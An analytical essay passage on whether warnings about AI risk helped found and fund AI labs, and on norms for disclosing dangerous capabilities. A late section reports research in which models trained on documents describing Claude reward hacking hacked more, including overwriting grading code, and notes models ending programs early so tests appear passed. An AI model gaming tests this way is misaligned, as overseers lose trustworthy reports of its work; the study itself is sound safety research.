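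The best argument for the strong form concerns the third question, whether another source would soon have supplied the idea. Altman said it was "impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014", and that people were afraid to talk to him. If so, very few people might have been willing to fund a rival to DeepMind without the writing about AI risk. But founders tend to exaggerate how isolated they were, and Google bought DeepMind for $650 million in 2014, which suggests the field was less disreputable than Altman remembers. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in front of an audience of 200 million. After that, any billionaire who distrusted Google would have had a reason to fund a rival, even without reading a book about superintelligence. My best guess is that without the warnings, OpenAI or something like it would have started a year or two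 later, but the evidence fits anything from no delay to no OpenAI.

The warnings may have mattered more for recruitment than for the idea itself. Musk told Altman that the whole point of the launch announcement was to attract talent. OpenAI first offered its founding researchers $175,000 a year, while one of them had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million from Facebook. When DeepMind tried to hire the team away on the eve of the launch, Altman reported that they were joking that DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. He also raised their pay by $100,000. But the draft opening of the announcement mentioned benefiting humanity and being free of financial obligations, not catastrophe, so it is hard to tell how many of the researchers came because they were afraid of AI and how many because they liked the idea of a well-funded non-profit.

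### Anthropic

In early 2016, Dario Amodei, who later led the group that founded Anthropic, was an AI researcher at Google. He shared a house in San Francisco with his sister Daniela and her fiancé, Holden Karnofsky, who had founded a philanthropy that promoted effective altruism. To Vima, reprinting a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that in a debate there, Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that if AI was going to change everyone's life, its makers had to tell all 300 million Americans. Amodei and Karnofsky thought it might be unwise to broadcast the most bullish views of AI to the public, and Amodei preferred to tell the government first. Amodei joined OpenAI a few months later, impressed by the people it had hired.

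He left at the end of 2020, mostly citing safety and trust. In a long memo during his last weeks, he distinguished market companies, such as OpenAI, which try to improve the world by selling products, from "public-good" companies, which would research safety and address the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market. Metz and colleagues report that he disliked where Microsoft's investment was taking OpenAI, and that before he left, he and others asked the board to remove Altman.

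An older grievance was a 2017 plan to raise money by selling governments the rights to OpenAI's future AGI. Amodei wrote to his colleagues that December that the plan would intensify an arms race, according to *一场改变AI格局的决裂* (Long, 2026), a Chinese summary of an investigation by The Atlantic. OpenAI told The Atlantic that it had never considered selling AGI to any country.

The split also had ordinary causes, of the kind that lead people to leave companies whether or not they worry about AI risk. Amodei felt that Altman underplayed his contributions, and he was angry to learn that Altman and Brockman were meeting Barack Obama without him. When Altman asked him to stay, Amodei demanded to report directly to the board and said he could not work with Brockman.

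Anthropic's founders had clearly encountered the warnings, but they did not need them to become interested in building AI. They had just built GPT-3, then among the most advanced language models. Without fear of AI, some of them might have stayed at OpenAI and built GPT-3's successors, and others might have left anyway after a quarrel. In either case, they would have continued much the same work.

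The warnings did bring in money. Alexander writes that most of Anthropic's first $580 million came from rationalists and effective altruists whom the company had convinced with its emphasis on safety. A team that had built GPT-3 could probably have raised money from ordinary investors too, on other terms. The most likely difference the warnings made was therefore to add a competitor at the front of the field, which matters to anyone who worries about racing. Cowen advised his readers to "solve for the equilibrium", noting drily that Anthropic soon intended to outdo OpenAI.

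### Whether others would have built it anyway

The simplest reply to Habryka and Pace is that AI was advancing without help from people who feared it. In the autumn of 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a professor in Toronto, and two graduate students published a neural network that recognised objects in photographs with surprising accuracy. The Chinese company Baidu offered them $12 million. Hinton then held an auction in which Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind bid for the three of them. He stopped it at $44 million, while the price was still rising, because they wanted to work for Google. The bidders were reacting to a result in image recognition. By the end of that year Google and Facebook were also trying to buy DeepMind.

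This reply shows that deep learning would have flourished, but it is less conclusive about AGI, since a company can want better photo search without trying to build AGI. Few people took AGI seriously before 2015. If most of them came to it through writing on risk, their absence would have mattered more than one would expect for such a small group. Amodei may be an example. In 2017 he wrote a 26-page internal essay arguing that machine intelligence depends mainly on scale, and Long credits it with pushing OpenAI towards large language models. But his colleague Alec Radford laid the groundwork for the GPT series, using a design that Google researchers had published. People elsewhere could have combined that design with an emphasis on scale, though nobody knows when they would have done so.

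Google's response to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, is the clearest sign that OpenAI's existence changed anything. Google hurried out its own chatbot, Bard, and three months after ChatGPT's release Google's shares had fallen by 11%. Google evidently had enough of the technology to respond quickly, but had felt no urgency to release it. So OpenAI probably got chatbots to the public sooner and intensified the competition that followed. It is hard to blame a book from 2014 for this, because by the time ChatGPT came out Musk had left OpenAI, and OpenAI had formed a for-profit company and taken Microsoft's money.

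Another reply is that warnings did draw these founders in, but the alternative was worse. Alexander asks whether people worried about AI should prefer that OpenAI build superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, had said that AI would be fine and that it was "irresponsible" to warn people about existential risk, so Alexander expected Facebook to take fewer precautions. He invented the dates to illustrate the tradeoff, and notes that the answer could change if the choice were between 2030 and 2060, because 30 years might be enough to work out how to make the technology safe.

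The argument therefore depends on how much more careful the worried founders have been in practice. DeepMind's founders turned down a higher offer from Facebook and sold to Google because Facebook would not agree to ban military uses and accept an independent ethics board. Alexander later described Google as stripping DeepMind of its autonomy. Yudkowsky thinks that some of Anthropic's employees are noticeably better than the rest of the industry and OpenAI's management is noticeably worse, but that none of this makes a difference.

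Worried founders may also have made concern about the risk more respectable, because a danger is harder to dismiss as science fiction when the heads of the leading companies acknowledge it. Alexander adds that the companies employ safety researchers, pay them well and give them access to the latest models. People who think safety research needs advanced models to study will count this as a large benefit, as Cowen does, but those who think time is the scarce resource will not. The companies' founding documents cannot show which view is right.

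All of this evidence also starts from companies that succeeded. Almost none of the many readers of *Superintelligence* founded an AI company. Some presumably went into safety research or stayed away from AI, and nobody has written a history of them. The same caution applies to evidence about employees. Kevin Roose, who wrote the New York Times profile of Yudkowsky, routinely meets staff at top AI companies who say that Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction inspired their choice of career, but a technology reporter is much less likely to meet readers it put off working in AI.

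### What investors had seen before they paid

If risk claims attract money, they should show up in the order of events before large investments. The main early ones look like this:

| Investment | Amount | What came before it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thiel's firm in DeepMind, 2010 | About $2.25 million | Yudkowsky's introduction and the founders' pitch | Metz and colleagues |
| Google's hiring of Hinton's team, 2012 | $44 million | A published result in image recognition | Metz and colleagues |
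| Google's purchase of DeepMind, 2014 | $650 million | A demonstration of a system that learned Atari games | Metz and colleagues |
| Donations to OpenAI as a non-profit | About $135 million | A public-interest mission and, for Musk, fear of Google | Fortune |
| Microsoft in OpenAI, from 2019 | $3 billion | Talks about a commercial partnership | Metz and colleagues |
| Anthropic's early funding | $580 million | A pitch about safety, for most of the money | Astral Codex Ten |
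| Amazon and Google in Anthropic, 2023 | $6 billion | The success of ChatGPT | Metz and colleagues |

Donations to OpenAI and early funding for Anthropic add up to about $715 million, or 7% of the total. Even that overstates the money that followed warnings, because some donors must have had other motives. Musk gave OpenAI less than $45 million and other donors gave more than $90 million, although the founders had announced a commitment of $1 billion. Musk had insisted on that figure so that OpenAI would not sound hopeless compared with Google and Facebook.

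Small early sums can matter more than their size suggests, because a company that can't raise them never reaches the larger rounds. But the large investors seem to have wanted evidence that the technology worked. Bill Gates told Altman and Brockman that he doubted language models would succeed, and that he wouldn't change his mind until one could pass an advanced school biology exam. In August 2022 they returned with GPT-4, which got 59 of 60 questions right. By October Microsoft was adding the technology to its products.

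### Warnings as advertising

Another criticism is that warnings about AI help sell it, whether or not the people giving them are afraid. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts about its technology and turns them into warnings. *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects it with the writer Cory Doctorow's complaint about Meta's "mind-control ray", meaning the overblown claim that Meta's technology is irresistibly good at making people buy things. Critics who call that technology a menace also tell investors that it works.

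Vinsel mainly faulted the critics. Vice extended the idea to the industry in a podcast on AI doom, suggesting that people say a technology could ruin us all "when they're selling something". An exaggerated warning falls outside Bostrom's definition of an information hazard, but it could still attract money and talent to the field.

Recent versions of this suspicion focus on Anthropic. In *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, d'Ancona (2026) contrasts the company's "pious claims about averting an AI apocalypse" with its trillion-dollar flotation. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) writes that the company built itself around the fear that AI could end humanity and is now losing some of the allies who helped make it. The suspicion is strongest when a company announces a model it considers too dangerous for general release, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

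There is good evidence that Anthropic uses safety as a brand. To Vima reports that the strategy, as staff know it, is to present the company as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals, and that Anthropic ran a Super Bowl campaign attacking advertisements in chatbots. This differs from what the critics allege, because a company can advertise its product as safer than its rivals' without persuading customers that the technology might end civilisation.

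The companies usually answer that the danger and the benefits are both real, so a person can sincerely warn about AI and also build it. Suleyman told the New York Times that he saw no contradiction, because the goal was to mitigate the downsides, not to stop the technology. The private records mostly support their sincerity. Altman published his fears before he had a laboratory to promote, although only months before. Musk complained about DeepMind in emails he had no reason to expect investors to read, and Amodei argued in his own living room against telling the public too much.

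Sincere warnings can still work as advertising. The best example in these histories is Hassabis's lunch with Musk. Hassabis was cultivating rich backers when he mentioned that AI might destroy humanity, and Musk soon invested in DeepMind. The company then had no revenue and little to demonstrate, so a claim about danger was one of the few ways to convey how powerful the technology might become. Investors in later rounds had other evidence, because they could try the models and read the financial accounts. A warning also gives them reasons to hesitate, because it invites regulation and lawsuits.

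Share prices could help measure how much of this effect remains. If warnings work as advertising, a company's shares should rise when its executives describe a danger without announcing a new capability or better sales. But Anthropic had no public share price until November 2026, and Google and Microsoft earn so much from other businesses that their share prices would barely change.

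## Deciding whether to mention a capability at all

AI safety researchers have had to decide whether to mention a capability when publishing their own work. Someone who studies why AI systems misbehave may notice a way to make them more capable, and publishing the safety result can reveal that method. Since 2010, several groups have made rules for such cases. Most of the rules concern research ideas rather than warnings, but a person who wants to warn about a capability faces much the same choice, and the rules are old enough that some of their drawbacks are now known.

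### MIRI's silence by default

In November 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on making AI systems pursue what people intend, made its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Nate Soares explained in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) that most results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. This reversed the usual scientific practice of publishing unless there is a reason not to. In *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Axios called the policy the most extreme reaction it had seen to the question of openness in potentially dangerous research.

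Soares, who then ran MIRI, explained the danger by comparing MIRI's results to interval arithmetic and probability theory. Interval arithmetic keeps track of the possible error in each result of a calculation. It doesn't make computers faster, and if MIRI's results were like that, everyone should have them. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to how people discovered machine learning. Soares could not tell in advance which of the two MIRI's results would resemble, and he thought it might take a very long time to find out.

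His other reasons had less to do with danger. Writing up half-formed ideas takes time, and he thought few outsiders would gain from them, much as most physicists could skip Faraday's notebooks and wait for Maxwell's equations. Researchers had also reported that they avoided whole areas of thought when they expected to publish, and that they thought more freely at closed retreats. These reports come from inside the institute, so they are weak evidence, but it makes sense to have the idea first and then decide whether to publish it.

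Soares expected the policy to make it harder to recruit, raise money and get useful criticism, and he thought MIRI would feel the full effect of most of these problems. In December 2020 he wrote that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", which MIRI quoted in its 2024 strategy update. Secrecy may not have caused the failure, since plenty of open alignment research has failed too. But outsiders can't learn much from research they never saw, and some may be repeating the same failed work.

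Most of MIRI's reasons for keeping its results private don't apply to warnings. One reason was that it thought outsiders could do little with the results, but a warning is only worth giving if outsiders can act on it.

### Conjecture's list of secrets

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) deals with attention more directly. Conjecture, an alignment startup, wanted to avoid hastening AGI, and its policy gives five examples of information that staff should presume hazardous. Three are ordinary trade secrets, namely code, techniques and theories that make it faster to train a model. The other two are the fact that Conjecture has used a published technique to speed up training and the fact that it is interested in doing so. Staff may not reveal either to outsiders, because Conjecture thinks this would draw more attention to the technique. That is an attention hazard in Bostrom's strict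 sense, because the technique is already public.

Keeping quiet would do more good at a company like Google than at Conjecture. If a leading laboratory adopts a neglected method, rivals learn that people with a large computing budget tested it and liked it. They learn much less from a startup's interest.

Under Conjecture's policy, every project is secret, private or public. Only named individuals may know about a secret project, and only members of named groups may know about a private one. Anyone may ask to start a project in secret, and the default is to agree. Making a private project public requires the consent of every member and of a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Conjecture dismisses people who leak on purpose, including senior managers. Staff who are asked directly must still admit that they are following a secrecy policy and explain why.

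Conjecture justified the small circles with a calculation. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is 74%. At 95% each it falls to 21%, and at 90% to 4%. The calculation assumes that people leak independently of one another. It applies equally to warnings given in confidence, so somebody who privately briefs 30 officials about a dangerous capability should expect the information to leak.

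Keeping information within a trusted circle also does little to stop the most capable adversaries, who are best able to use it. A commenter in *Publishing alignment research and infohazards*, a forum discussion, suspected that hardly any vetting or security measures would keep out a determined government.

### Ideas that are already public

According to an argument on LessWrong, mentioning an idea that is already public can bring it to more people's attention. People often defend mentioning such ideas by saying they are already out there, but if 85% of the people who might misuse an idea have noticed it, one more article can still raise the figure to 87%. Labelling the idea as frightening doesn't help, because that tells readers it is powerful. Under the strictest version of the argument, researchers should keep nearly all their ideas about AI, including most safety research, to private conversations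 or to themselves.

Another article about a dangerous capability can make more attackers aware of it, and Esvelt relied on this premise when he left out his citations on horsepox. But the decision to publish should also take into account the benefit of informing people who could stop an attack. If an article raised awareness from 85% to 87% among attackers and from 20% to 60% among the people who could stop them, most people would publish it.

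Other researchers on the forum objected that ideas don't spread so easily, because most published ideas about AI fail, everyone in the field has a favourite, and busy people ignore suggestions that nobody has tested. People in the field don't know which ideas are correct. This fits Bostrom's search argument and suggests a practical distinction between speculating about a capability and confirming it. An outsider who speculates that models could soon do something dangerous adds one more option to an adversary's long list, while an engineer at a leading company who confirms that a model has done it lets the adversary discard most of the other options.

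*Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* proposes that if another researcher tells you in confidence something they consider dangerous, you should not pass it on, even if you find the worry absurd. ("Exfohazard" is forum slang for information that should not leak.) You may still discuss it if you already knew it or later work it out yourself. Without this rule, telling you would have been a mistake by the colleague's own standards, and they would presumably say less next time.

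### Roko's basilisk

LessWrong's best-known attempt to suppress an idea failed. In July 2010, a user called Roko argued that a future superintelligent AI might punish people who had known about the dangers of AI but had not given all their spare income to reduce them. The threat would give people a reason to donate now. The punishment would mainly apply to people who had thought about the argument, so reading it supposedly put the reader at risk. *Roko's basilisk*, a reference article on the affair, says that commenters broadly rejected the argument. Once the AI exists, punishing people for past decisions would use up resources and gain it nothing.

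Yudkowsky, who had founded the forum, called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and the discussion, and banned the subject for several years. A few months later an anonymous editor on another site, RationalWiki, wrote that LessWrong's users believed the argument. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* points out that the ban kept those users from replying on their own forum, so RationalWiki remained the main source on the subject for years. In 2014 the webcomic xkcd mentioned the basilisk, and Slate called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". One user, waitingforgodel, retaliated against deletions on the forum by announcing, in *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours*, a website that would list posts as moderators removed them.

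This is an unusually clear case of the Streisand effect. Most people who know about the basilisk heard of it because of the ban. Without the ban, an obscure argument that commenters had already rejected in its own thread would probably not have reached the readers of Slate.

Yudkowsky later explained that he had never thought Roko's version was right. He was afraid that some variant might work, and he saw no reason to take even a small chance because nobody could benefit from reading it. Refusing any risk is reasonable for an idea with no use at all, although he left out the effect of deleting the post. It is a poor rule for warnings, which usually have some benefit to weigh against the risk.

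One affair can't show how often suppression backfires, as *Roko's basilisk* itself acknowledges.

### Christiano's case for sharing

The most developed argument for openness is Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). Christiano, an alignment researcher, had helped start ARC Evals (now METR), a team that tests language models for dangerous capabilities. He wanted the team to publish more of its test tasks, its results, and its descriptions of what the models do well and badly. He would even have included small improvements to agents, which are systems that use a language model to carry out a task step by step, when these were hard to separate from the results.

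Christiano starts with the harm that ignorance causes. A developer who underestimates a model will spend too little on protecting it from theft. A careful developer may wrongly assume that a model can't tell a test from real use, and so trust a test that the model has recognized as one. Governments respond largely to what AI can do, and unless there is a disaster first, they depend on somebody to tell them. Christiano thought a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of percent.

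The cost is that AI may progress faster. People who learn that models are better than they thought will invest more, and a precise account of a model's failures may help researchers to fix them. Christiano gives several reasons to think this cost is modest:

- People who build language models already know roughly what they can do, so publication mostly informs outsiders.
- Those who want to build AI as fast as possible are already running short of chips and trained staff, so one more enthusiast adds little.
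- Useful tricks tend to turn up anyway. Several people independently found that GPT-3 did better when it reasoned in steps, within two months of its release.
- Faster progress now uses up easy improvements that somebody would otherwise have made later.

He gives rough numbers for the last of these. If better agents bring AI forward by one day now, he guesses that progress will be half a day slower later, though he is sympathetic to anything from 0 to 0.9 days. He also guesses that an extra day once AI is very powerful is worth at least two days now, because researchers will have more realistic systems to study and governments will be paying attention. If a late day is worth exactly two days now, losing one day now and regaining half a day later breaks even, and if it is worth more, the acceleration is a net gain. But if only a tenth of a day is regained, a late day would have to be worth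 ten days now to break even.

Christiano also argues that an agent built from a language model is safer than an equally capable system that is one large opaque network, because the agent works through steps that people can read. His overall "wild guess" is that the benefits of sharing are 5 to 10 times the harm from acceleration.

One objection is that progress has momentum, because early success attracts money and people that speed up later progress. Christiano thought the previous decade was evidence against this, but conceded that the question was not straightforward. The growth of investment since 2023 looks more like momentum than like a field running out of easy gains, though nobody knows how much investment would have grown if testers had published less.

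Another objection to Christiano's proposal is that the large investors in AI companies responded mainly to demonstrated capability, which is what he wants to publish. But Google and Microsoft saw private demonstrations and did not need an outside tester to publish anything, which fits his claim that the people driving progress are the least affected by published results.

His optimism about agents has held up less well. He expected that they might become as useful as people before any serious reward hacking appeared. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. By 2025 researchers had caught models ending a program early so that the tests appeared to have passed. This weakens the case for accelerating agents, but not the case for telling people what agents do, which it arguably strengthens.

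Christiano had also encouraged the team whose work he wanted published, so his conclusion might look self-serving. He replied that he had supported the team because he already held that view. The team was more cautious than he was, and left out the transcripts and agent details when it described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude that summer.

### The unilateralist's curse

Christiano did not think that small groups should act alone against the consensus about a risk. He believed that most AI safety researchers agreed with him about sharing, and wrote that he would become more sceptical if they did not. Such restraint guards against the unilateralist's curse, in which any one of many people can release something, so the most optimistic person's judgment determines whether it is released.

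*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the curse with a simple model. Several people each consider an action that would affect everyone, such as publishing a result. All of them want what is best for everyone, but each has only a rough estimate of whether publication would do more good than harm. If the result is harmful and each person independently has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it safe, the probability that at least one of *N* people publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

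Suppose ten people know about a dangerous capability and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to release. The chance that all ten stay silent is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one releases it is about 65%. With 20 people, that chance rises to 88%.

These figures hold only if people make their mistakes independently. If all ten have read the same persuasive essay, they will tend to make the same mistake, and the chance of a release falls back towards 10%. Colleagues in a small field probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

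The paper's historical examples include the design of the hydrogen bomb. Only four governments are thought to have known it by the late 1970s, and each kept it secret. Staff at The Progressive, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. They may have been right, but the decision was made by whoever was most in favour of publishing.

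Bostrom and his co-authors suggest three remedies. One is for people to share and discuss their evidence, although discussing a dangerous idea may itself spread the hazard. Another is for each person to correct their own judgement by asking what they would believe if everyone else who knew the secret had decided against publishing. In one version of the model, a person acting alone should publish whenever the expected value is positive. If four people could each publish, each should do so only if they estimate the benefit to be at least one standard deviation above zero, where the standard deviation measures the typical error in an estimate.

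The most common recommendation is to defer to the group, either by holding a vote or by acting only if you think a majority would agree. You can do this while still believing that the others are wrong. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people who allow for their own fallibility mostly avoid the unilateralist's curse even without deferring, so it is a mistake to treat the curse as a law of group behaviour. But the person most likely to publish may also be the least likely to allow for their own fallibility.

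Deferring to the majority corrects scattered errors but amplifies a shared bias, so it works badly if the group is too cautious. Suppose a warning would do good, but each of 11 researchers has a 60% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, perhaps because caution is fashionable among them. A majority vote would then suppress the warning about 75% of the time. If any one of them could give the warning alone, the chance that all 11 would stay silent is less than 1%.

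Some historical cases seem to count against the principle of deference. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, on the American war in Vietnam, when most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues concede that a good deal of progress came from people who defied their contemporaries, but they suggest that successful rebels may simply be easier to remember. They also note that scholars in past ages may have been far too deferential, in which case the curse pushed them in a useful direction. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses the concession about progress to argue against them.

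The curse also works in reverse when any one person can block an action. Conjecture required every member of a private project to agree before publication. If publication would do good but each of a project's ten members has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, somebody will block it 65% of the time. The rule about colleagues' confidences has a similar effect, because the most worried researcher decides for everyone they have told. A group that adopts several such rules keeps its optimists from acting alone, but it also lets its most pessimistic members make the decision.

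### Models that read the warnings

A newer worry is that warnings could influence AI systems themselves. Companies train language models on text from the internet, which includes articles on how AI might go wrong. If a model learns from these articles that systems like itself deceive people, it may become more likely to do so.

Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025) tested this at Anthropic in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They had a Claude model write two large sets of documents, one in which Claude always hacks its reward when it gets the chance and one in which it never does. The documents discussed the behaviour without giving examples of it. The researchers then trained several models further on one set or the other, and gave the models tasks designed to tempt them, such as writing a glowing review of a mediocre phone.

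| Model | Reward hacking before | After documents in which Claude hacks | After documents in which it never does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest in the test series | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

One exception to the pattern was the second-largest model in the series, which did not hack more after reading that Claude hacks. The researchers were unsure why. Blatant cheating stayed rare. On programming puzzles, Haiku tried to overwrite its grading code in 0.02% of cases before the first set of documents and 0.09% after.

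Both sets of documents mention reward hacking about equally often, but one increased reward hacking and the other reduced it because they made different claims about Claude. However, even the reassuring documents made the largest model reason more about its reward, in 2.2% of responses instead of 0.5%. Hu and colleagues think this happened because some of those documents discuss how best to maximise reward.

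The effect also required a lot of text. The first set contained about 150 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), and most of the change came within the first 59 million, or roughly 44 million words. The models processed all of it at the end of their initial training, when it was likely to have the most influence. When the researchers applied more realistic versions of the later training that companies use to make models helpful and harmless, the models stopped overwriting test code, and any other effects that remained were much weaker. The researchers wrote that the results indicated no immediate safety concern for current models.

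One person's article is very unlikely to change how a model behaves. Thousands of articles that repeat the same prediction might, particularly if future models learn more from less text, as Hu and colleagues expect. Writers can also take a less drastic precaution than silence. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) includes "canary strings", distinctive sequences of characters that let a company recognise a document and leave it out of its training data. This works only if companies filter for the strings and people who quote the paper copy them too.

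### Which rules survive in 2026

MIRI has changed course the most. It scaled back its ambitions for alignment research in 2021 and 2022, and its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that its top priority was now public communication and policy. MIRI had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to halt development of the most advanced AI. Late in 2024, a member of its communications team wrote that some alignment research continued, though much less than before.

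MIRI does not appear to have formally withdrawn the 2018 policy, but there is now less research for it to cover. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a MIRI employee described closed-by-default research as a stance adopted years ago and thought people overestimated how much work MIRI had withheld because of it.

MIRI's secrecy policy covered technical results and never prevented it from saying that AI is dangerous, so its move to publicity is less of a reversal than it looks. Still, the people who were most careful about leaking ideas have concluded that a loud public warning is worth its risks. They reached that view after losing confidence in the alternative, so it reflects how they weigh the risks of speaking against the risks of doing nothing, and provides little evidence about how large an attention hazard is.

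Conjecture's policy was still on its website in August 2026, though that does not show that staff follow it. LessWrong dropped its ban on discussing the basilisk long ago. METR publishes reports on subjects as sensitive as how much AI is speeding up AI research, so Christiano's side of the argument has largely won among people who test models.

### Questions to ask before speaking

The experience of these groups suggests some questions for a person who knows of a dangerous capability and has not yet mentioned it.

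- **Who could reduce the harm, and do they already know?** If nobody can do anything with the warning, it has a cost and no benefit. If five companies can fix the problem, they should probably hear first.
- **Would you be speculating or confirming?** A guess from an outsider changes little. Confirmation from someone with access to the model tells rivals and criminals where to look, even if the idea has been in print for years.
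- **How soon would it come out anyway?** If others are likely to publish within weeks, silence buys only those weeks. If the idea is obscure and nobody else seems to be near it, silence may buy years.
- **Who else knows, and why have they kept quiet?** If nine other people know and none has spoken, find out their reasons before assuming that they are timid. They may know of a harm that you have missed.
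- **Does your group ever decide to publish?** If it has considered twenty cases and released nothing, its agreement that you should stay silent is weak evidence. Ask someone outside it who can keep a confidence and has no stake in the answer.
- **Has the idea already appeared somewhere you control?** Deleting it may attract more readers than leaving it alone, especially if people have begun to discuss it.

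When the answers conflict, it usually makes sense to start by warning only the smallest audience that can act and to widen it later if needed, because a public warning can't be made private again.

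## Choosing how much detail a warning gives

Once someone has decided to give a warning, they still have to choose its specificity, which is how much it says about which capability exists, what it affects and how it works. Suppose a company finds that its AI model can break into a popular make of office router. It could publish any of these, in order of increasing detail:

| What the company publishes | Defenders | Attackers | Competitors |
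|---|---|---|---|
| A general class of danger: "AI is getting good at breaking into network equipment" | Can plan and budget, but have nothing to fix | Learn that the area is promising | Learn little, unless they doubted it |
| The affected system and a protective step: "Owners of this router should turn off remote access" | Can protect themselves today | Learn which product to examine, and roughly where | Learn little more |
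| A test score or crossed threshold: "Our model took over 14 of 20 test routers" | Learn how urgent the problem is | Learn that the attack works often enough to be worth trying | Learn how far ahead the company is |
| An outline of the method: "It combines two flaws in the login page" | Can look for the same mistake in other products | Can skip most of the search | Learn which approach to reproduce |
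| The full result: working code | Can check the claim and test repairs | Can attack at once | Can measure their own models against it |

The value to defenders does not rise in proportion to the danger. Most owners of the router need little more than the advice to turn off remote access. They would follow it whether the model had succeeded 14 times or 9, so the score adds little for them, although a rival company would find it the most interesting part of the warning. The outline and the code mainly help specialists, such as the manufacturer that has to write the fix.

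Protective advice also reveals information, because an attacker can infer from it that the flaw is probably in the remote-access feature. The company could make this less obvious by recommending several precautions at once, but then some owners would decide the advice was too much trouble.

### Comparing the harm added with the harm averted

The harm a warning adds is the number of actors who start looking for the dangerous capability because of it, times each one's chance of succeeding before a fix, times the harm per success. The warning is worth giving if it helps defenders prevent more harm than it adds.

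In an example with invented numbers, a detailed warning about the router leads 200 people to start looking for the flaw. Each has a 0.5% chance of exploiting it before the repair arrives, and each success does $10 million of harm. On average one person succeeds, so the warning adds $10 million of harm. If it also lets owners prevent $30 million of harm, it is worth giving. But if each person's chance is 2%, four succeed on average and do $40 million of harm, so the warning is not worth giving. The break-even chance is 1.5%.

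Hardly anyone could estimate such a chance to within a factor of four, so the calculation won't settle close cases. It is more useful for seeing which number a detail changes. A general announcement mostly affects how many people start looking, while an outline or working code affects each person's chance of success. Waiting for the repair before publishing lowers that chance because attackers have less time. The harm per success depends on who uses the system, and is zero if nobody does.

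A warning can pass this test and still be too detailed. Suppose the advice to turn off remote access would avert $28 million of harm and give each of the 200 newcomers a 0.1% chance. That chance would add $2 million of harm, so the net benefit would be $26 million. Adding an outline of the method would avert another $2 million but raise the chance to 0.5%, reducing the net benefit to $20 million. The longer warning would still be much better than silence, but $6 million worse than the shorter one. People who defend a disclosure often compare it only with silence.

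### An idea that contains its own method

Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins of Collaborations Pharmaceuticals ran the experiment in which a drug-design program produced toxic molecules. They did it for a Swiss conference on weapons risks and published it in 2022 with two specialists in the misuse of science. Their paper included the idea, the running time and the number of molecules (40,000), but left out the molecules themselves and the details of the method.

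Several people helped choose that level of detail. According to Ekins, in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, the Swiss government laboratory behind the conference approved the text before the authors submitted it. The journal's editor and reviewers, who had access to material that readers would not see, then removed details that the authors had left in after their own cuts. The company's account, *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*, mentions how difficult it was to give enough information without being too vague.

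Partial publication of this kind is unusual in the United States. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that since 1985 federal policy on fundamental research has recognised only open publication and classification. Journals that received alarming papers on viruses have almost always printed them in full. The toxic-molecule paper shows that authors and editors can agree on partial publication without a government order.

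However, they had less choice than the table suggests. The idea of reversing the program's scoring is most of the method, so a general warning reveals almost as much as an outline. They could withhold the molecules and the technical settings, but they could not warn other companies without spreading the idea.

People disagree about whether the idea was new to anyone. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) wrote that almost anyone in computational drug design knows that a program built to reduce toxicity can be made to increase it, in a few hours and for about $100 of computing. He also thought the result was of little use to attackers, because existing nerve agents are deadly enough, the usual antidotes would work on new ones of the same type, and the software can't reliably predict whether a molecule could be made cheaply or stored.

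His points about weapons are persuasive, but the authors are a counterexample to his claim about what everyone knew. They had worked in the field for decades and wrote that they had never thought of misuse before the invitation. If specialists with the right software had not considered it, other companies probably hadn't either. That makes the warning more useful to defenders and, to some extent, to a chemist with bad intentions.

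Publication drew considerable attention. Ekins lists talks to international bodies that deal with chemical weapons, and contacts with the White House, the FBI and a US defence agency. People also emailed to ask for the molecules, and the company refused. Nobody has said who they were, and some may only have been curious. In terms of the comparison above, publication increased the number of people looking, while the omissions lowered each person's chance of success.

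Ekins later asked whether the paper should have been published at all, and recommended weighing risks and benefits before starting such work. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, by founding members of the US advisory board on biosecurity, similarly proposes questions to answer before an experiment begins, including whether the experiment addresses a problem humanity needs to solve to protect itself. Limiting detail is easier at that stage because there is not yet a list of molecules that could leak.

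### Asking people not to build something

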